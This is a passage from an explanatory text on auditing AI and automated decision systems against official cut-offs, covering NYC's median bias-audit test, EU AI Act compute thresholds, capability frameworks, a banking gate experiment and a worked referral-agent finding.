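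Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, used an even stricter control. They studied 37 cases in which rewording a question made a model switch from the right answer to a wrong one, though the rewording was meant to leave the task unchanged. They then edited one component of the model, moving its activations toward those it had for the original wording.

| Direction of the edit, all of matched size | Wrong answers repaired |
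|---|---|
| From the original wording of the same question | 16 of 37 |
| From other questions with the same correct letter | 10 of 148 |
| Random | 0 of 148 |

The second row controls for the possibility that an edit works simply by pushing the model towards the letter B. That push explains a few repairs, but far fewer than the matching direction achieves. The result is still narrow, since the 37 cases come from only 23 questions and an earlier version of the edit showed no clear benefit across all cases.

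Hu and colleagues also found that a local edit doesn't reproduce the full effect of changing the text, because the rest of the model still processes the old text. So the agent might refer a complaint when the auditor rewrites it as more serious, but not when the auditor edits the severity direction. The difference could mean that the auditor has the wrong direction, or that the agent also responds to other parts of the file. The rewritten files are better evidence for a claim about how the agent treats more serious complaints.

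## Applying official cut-offs and writing the finding

An auditor who has measured a whole response curve may still have to give a yes-or-no answer about which side of a legal or policy cut-off the system is on. The auditor can give that answer and also report the curve. Doing both is harder when the official test splits a graded variable, as New York City's test for hiring tools does.

### New York City's median test

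Since 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that screen candidates with automated tools to get a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor and publish a summary. Some of these tools select candidates, while others give each candidate a score. For scores, *§ 5-300 Definitions* in the Rules of the City of New York uses the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample:

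$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{share of the group above the sample median}}{\text{the same share in the highest-scoring group}}$$

In a constructed example, 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio at the median is 1.0. But the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, of whom 16 are men and 4 are women. The interview rates are 16% for men and 4% for women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.25. If sex made no difference to the scores, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

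| Candidates interviewed, from the top | Men | Women | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 40 | 28 | 12 | 0.43 |
| 60 | 37 | 23 | 0.62 |
| 80 | 44 | 36 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |

American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. By that standard, this tool is acceptable for an employer who interviews the top 80 candidates but not for one who interviews the top 60.

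The median test gives the right ratio for an employer who interviews half of all applicants, but many employers can't interview that many. In a comment on *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023), the rulemaking page of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the hospital group NYU Langone Health reported 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in one year. That is about 29 applications per position, so the cut-off that matters to its applicants is probably far above the median.

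Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) criticised the median test in *Local Law 144* before the city adopted it. Their employer, the audit firm Holistic AI, also warned DCWP that the test's results could be misleading when scores cluster around two values (a bimodal distribution). In one of the paper's examples, two groups have normally distributed scores with the same average of 50, but one group's scores are more spread out. If the standard deviations are 6 and 14, about 5% of the less spread-out group and 24% of the other score above 60. The ratio of those rates is 0.20, although the ratio at the median is 1.

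They also studied real scores for 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company, which had trained ten models and used a score of 50 as its cut-off. They checked each model for gender and for ethnicity. In 4 of these 20 checks, the ratio at the median and the ratio at the company's own cut-off fell on different sides of 0.8 for one group:

| Model and group | Ratio at the median | Ratio at a score of 50 |
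|---|---|---|
| Predictor 1, Black candidates | 0.800 | 0.786 |
| Predictor 2, Asian candidates | 0.799 | 0.912 |
| Predictor 3, candidates of two or more ethnicities | 0.852 | 0.746 |
| Predictor 5, candidates of two or more ethnicities | 0.879 | 0.775 |

The difference for predictor 1 is trivial. For predictors 3 and 5, the median test would miss a disparity that affected real candidates. For predictor 2, it would make the tool look worse than it was in use.

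Filippi and colleagues propose averaging the ratio over all possible cut-offs, or reporting the share of cut-offs at which it is at least 0.8. Averaging can hide the same problem. For predictor 3 and candidates of two or more ethnicities, the average was 0.83, but the ratio at the company's cut-off was 0.75. Filippi and colleagues accept that an auditor who knows the cut-off should use it. An auditor who doesn't know it can publish the ratio at several cut-offs, as in the table of interviews above.

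### What a low ratio leads to

A low impact ratio does not in itself break Local Law 144. The city specifies where the auditor must split the scores, but sets no ratio at which an employer must act. According to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, employers need not act on the audit result under the city's guidance.

The result can still matter in court. In December 2025, New York State amended its human rights law to state expressly that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effect, even without intent to discriminate. An employer can defend a tool by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business, and that no less discriminatory practice would serve the same need. A published ratio of 1.0 would probably give little protection to an employer that interviewed 16 men and 4 women.

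The State Comptroller audited DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that DCWP reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of them never reached DCWP. DCWP has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

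The agency is also growing. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports plans for 71 more posts at the 450-person agency, and a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. More inspectors could catch missing or faulty audits, but they would not change what the median test measures.

### Finding the candidates who lost out

An impact ratio of 0.25 doesn't identify which women would have had an interview if they had been men. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, looks for such people by scoring each candidate twice, the second time replacing their protected attributes, and features closely linked to them, with those of the advantaged group. If the new score falls on the other side of the cut-off, the protected attributes changed the decision.

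Whether a difference in score changes the decision depends on how far the score is from the cut-off. Suppose the cut-off for an interview is 70. A woman who scores 68 and would score 71 as a man loses an interview over three points. Another who scores 40 and would score 50 as a man loses ten points, but wouldn't have got an interview either way.

Barach tested two ways of ranking decisions by how likely protected attributes were to have changed them, using census records in which a high income stood in for passing the screening. One ranking used the share of a candidate's score that came from protected attributes, and the other used the number of points by which the score moved. On a measure where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1, ranking by share scored 0.265 and ranking by points scored 0.963.

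Barach blames the poor result on the share's failure to account for distance from the cut-off. This can't be the whole explanation, because the number of points doesn't account for that distance either. The 0.963 is also not very surprising, because Barach used the same shift in scores to define which decisions had changed. An auditor who has both scores and the cut-off can identify the changed decisions exactly by comparing the scores with the cut-off, without a ranking. The ranking is useful for deciding which cases a person should review first.

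### Lines for compute and capability

Some official cut-offs apply to AI models themselves. As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses systemic risk, if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The provider must then notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. It is up to the provider to argue that a model above the cut-off is an exception, and the Commission can also designate a model below it as posing systemic risk.

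The graded quantity here is training compute. A common approximation for language models is six operations per parameter per training token. By this formula, a model with 100 billion parameters needs 9.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train on 16 trillion tokens and 1.02 × 10<sup>25</sup> to train on 17 trillion. Only the longer training run exceeds the cut-off, but there is no obvious reason to expect the two models to behave very differently. Models with equal training compute can also differ a great deal because of their data and training methods.

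Each point on a response curve for compute would require training another model, so an auditor can usually report only the estimated compute and its uncertainty, alongside the model's results on tests of dangerous capabilities. If the estimate for the smaller run could be 10% too low, its true compute might be above the cut-off. Developers may also choose to stop just below the cut-off, like the households that would cut their energy use just enough to avoid a fine.

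AI companies have set other cut-offs by describing capabilities in words. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has levels called High and Critical in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A model reaches High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could create unprecedented ones. The framework requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches High, and during development as well for one that reaches Critical.

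The level depends on how much a model would help someone cause severe harm. This has no agreed unit, so the company has to infer the level from many tests, and an auditor can't calculate how far a model is from the cut-off. Suppose a model completes nine of the ten stages of a simulated cyberattack by itself, and an expert can supply the missing stage in an hour. The company might reasonably place the model below Critical, but a regulator would want to know about the nine stages. The auditor should report the result of each test and explain which result kept the model below the cut-off.

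### Moving cases close to a gate

In *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance*, de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González (2026), researchers at the bank Santander, tested how moving cases close to official cut-offs affects an AI system's decisions. They gave Llama 3.1 70B invented banking cases, 300 in each experimental condition. The model had to approve each case, approve it with conditions, escalate it, defer it or decline it.

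In one arrangement, the model read the bank's policy as text and applied it by itself. In the other, separate software also enforced fixed rules called gates. For example, it declined any case with a money-laundering flag and a risk score above 0.7. The software also checked how well the model explained its other decisions.

To make the cases harder, the researchers gave each one a 60% chance of having its risk score moved to within 0.05 of a gate value (0.3, 0.7, 0.85 or 0.9). They also changed how complete the case files were, to between 0.2 and 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another condition left the risk scores alone but made the files less complete and removed some of their warning flags. These are the shares of correct decisions:

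| Cases | Policy as text only | With software gates |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42% | 91% |
| Moved near the gates | 34% | 64% |
| Less information, same risk scores | 33% | 39% |

The researchers fixed the correct answers before they moved the cases, so a case could cross a gate, get the decision that the policy now required, and still count as an error. The fall from 91% to 64% therefore may not show that the system handles cases near a cut-off badly.

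The change in completeness is also a problem. Files had an average completeness of 0.52 before the change, and about half of the changed ones would fall below 0.3, where the software forces the system to defer or escalate. The share of cases that the gates decided rose from 33% to 53%. Accuracy fell even further in the condition with less information, where no risk score moved, so closeness to a risk gate may explain little of the drop. With the policy as text only, the fall in accuracy from 42% to 34% is too small to distinguish from chance.

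The researchers also measured the share of deferrals that were too vague to help a human reviewer. With the gates, this share rose from 7% for ordinary cases to 26% for cases moved near the gates. These figures are not a fair measure of how well the model explains its deferrals, because deferrals written by the software count as perfectly informative by definition. When the model wrote its own deferrals under the gates, about 41% were too vague.

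A cleaner test would take one file and set its risk score to 0.66, 0.69, 0.71 and 0.74, keeping its completeness and flags the same. The auditor would work out the correct decision for each version and check whether the system's decision changes at 0.70. Software that compares a number with 0.70 will get this right unless it has a bug, so the test is most useful for a model that applies the policy itself.

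### Why have lines at all?

With a line at severity 7, the company can program the referral agent to comply and test it before release. If the rule instead required the agent to refer "grave" complaints, the company wouldn't know in advance which complaints the regulator had in mind, and might find out only when it was fined. A line can still seem arbitrary, because it treats cases just above and below it differently even when they are nearly the same.

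A fixed cut-off also protects people from unequal treatment. Under a vague rule, one inspector might excuse a hospital for deciding a complaint rated 8 by itself, while another fined a town hall for the same thing. With a fixed cut-off, the town hall could easily show that it was treated worse.

Cut-offs are also easier to enforce, because an inspector can count breaches instead of arguing about what "grave" means in each case. However, they do not guarantee good enforcement. New York's median test needs only simple arithmetic, yet DCWP missed most of the problems that the Comptroller found in the published audits.

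A regulator could set several cut-offs instead of one, for example by requiring the agent to refer 50% of complaints rated 5, 80% of those rated 7 and all of those rated 9. This gives the company just as much notice and avoids one large jump in its duties, but it is harder to enforce because the inspector needs enough complaints at each of these ratings to check each requirement.

These are good reasons to attach duties to a line, but not to discard the exact ratings.

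### Cases that fit no category

Keeping exact ratings doesn't help if the scale leaves out what matters about a case. Son (2026), in *Abductive Discretization and Residual Politics*, calls such a case a residual, meaning a repeated mismatch between people's situations and the categories, thresholds and rules of evidence that an institution uses. A residual differs from a statistical outlier because the case may be common and still have no suitable category.

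Suppose a company overcharges 10,000 customers by 20 euros each, and one of them complains. On this audit's severity scale, a loss of 20 euros to the complainant rates 2, so the agent may close the complaint by itself. A finer scale wouldn't help, because the rating measures only the harm to the complainant and leaves out the other 9,999 customers.

Son's real example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Officials treated minor inconsistencies as grounds for demanding large repayments, and families found it extremely difficult to challenge the logic that had made them suspects. Son argues that more documentation would not have solved this, because the officials would have kept documenting the same inadequate categories. The article proposes four remedies:

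- a residual ledger, which records what kind of mismatch occurred, how often, among which groups, and what happened to each case
- reports that keep people's own accounts of harm next to the standardised fields
- a public justification for every high-stakes threshold, including who is affected and what the institution traded off
- a procedure for revising the categories when the ledger shows a persistent problem.

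Son illustrates the procedure with an invented welfare chatbot that keeps telling people with irregular incomes that forms are missing. The ledger shows 27 residuals per 1,000 decisions, up from 9 a month earlier. When people take these cases further, the outcome contradicts the chatbot's first answer 42% of the time. A review board then adds a category for people whose evidence doesn't fit the standard forms.

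In the example, the remedy also depends on cut-offs of its own. One trigger for a revision is a rate above 20 per 1,000 in two consecutive 30-day windows. Rates of 9 and 27 don't meet this condition if the windows don't overlap, but they probably do if the institution calculates a new 30-day rate every day. Son says the trigger has been met but doesn't specify how far apart the windows are.

Son acknowledges that people could flood the ledger with complaints or push an institution into constant revisions, and suggests checking reports and waiting between changes. The proposal is conceptual and its numbers are illustrative, so there is no evidence yet that a ledger would reduce harm. An auditor can still adopt a small part of it with little effort by listing the test files that people couldn't rate or that clearly received a misleading rating. If these files all concern the same kind of complaint,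 the scale probably needs changing.

### When the result is close to the line

A verdict also needs a rule for uncertainty. Suppose a regulator requires an agent to refer at least 70% of certain complaints, and it refers 72% of a random sample of 500. The 95% interval runs from about 68% to 76%, so the agent's underlying rate could be above or below 70%.

The auditor can give a pass if the whole interval is above the cut-off, a fail if it is all below, and an inconclusive verdict otherwise. In this example, narrowing the interval to 2 points either side of the estimate would take about 1,900 complaints. If the regulator has to choose between pass and fail, it should decide in advance whether complainants or the company should bear the risk of a wrong verdict. Requiring the whole interval to be above 70% protects complainants, but a company whose agent really refers 72% of complaints will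 often fail.

If the rule applies to the complaints that the agent handled last year and the logs are complete, the auditor only has to count them, so there is no sampling uncertainty. The interval matters when the verdict is about how the agent will treat other complaints. Either way, mistakes in the severity ratings can put complaints on the wrong side of the cut-off.

### A model finding

In a final constructed example, a regulator requires agents to refer at least 70% of cases rated 5 to 9. The auditor tests agent C, which refers most severe cases but few of the gravest, on 100 different files at each rating. The auditor's finding could read:

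> Agent C meets the rule. It referred 75% of 500 test cases rated 5 to 9, which is 5 percentage points more than the rule requires (95% interval 2 to 8 points). With last year's mix of cases, it would have referred 89%. However, it referred only 15 of 100 cases rated 9, the most serious rating. It would fail if the rule also covered severity 4. It would also fail if cases rated 9 made up more than about 27% of the cases covered and the other ratings were equally common.

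The full record should include the response curve and the case mix, so that readers can check these figures:

| Severity | Referred | 95% interval | Share of last year's cases rated 5 to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 18% to 34% | Not covered |
| 5 | 95% | 89% to 98% | 40% |
| 6 | 95% | 89% to 98% | 25% |
| 7 | 95% | 89% to 98% | 20% |
| 8 | 75% | 66% to 82% | 10% |
| 9 | 15% | 9% to 23% | 5% |

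The 75% figure weights each rating equally, while the 89% figure weights the ratings by last year's cases. Agent C passes more easily with last year's mix because the cases it handles worst are rare. A specialist hospital might have a very different mix. If 40% of its covered cases were rated 9 and the rest were spread evenly over the other four ratings, the agent would refer only 60% of all covered cases and fail.

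The limit of 27% comes from the same calculation. The average referral rate for severities 5 to 8 is 90%, so if a share w of the cases is rated 9, the overall rate is

$$0.90(1 - w) + 0.15w = 0.90 - 0.75w$$

This falls below 0.70 when w is greater than 0.267.

The record should also give the verdict at nearby cut-points, with the required rate still at 70% and each rating equally common:

| Severities covered | Referred | 95% interval | Verdict |
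|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 9 | 67% | 64% to 69% | Fail |
| 5 to 9 | 75% | 72% to 78% | Pass |
| 6 to 9 | 70% | 67% to 73% | Inconclusive |
| 7 to 9 | 62% | 58% to 66% | Fail |

Agent C clearly passes at only one of these four cut-points. This doesn't change the verdict, because the rule covers severities 5 to 9 and the auditor has no authority to choose another range. But it shows the regulator that the pass depends heavily on where the cut-point is set.

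A change in the agent could also reverse the verdict. If an update lowered the referral rate at severities 5, 6 and 7 by 9 points each, the overall rate would fall just below 70%. The auditor should therefore repeat the test after every update.

The regulator can deal with severity 9 directly by adding a minimum referral rate for each rating. If it required agents to refer at least half of the cases at every rating from 5 to 9, agent C would clearly fail, and the auditor could reach that verdict from the same 500 files.
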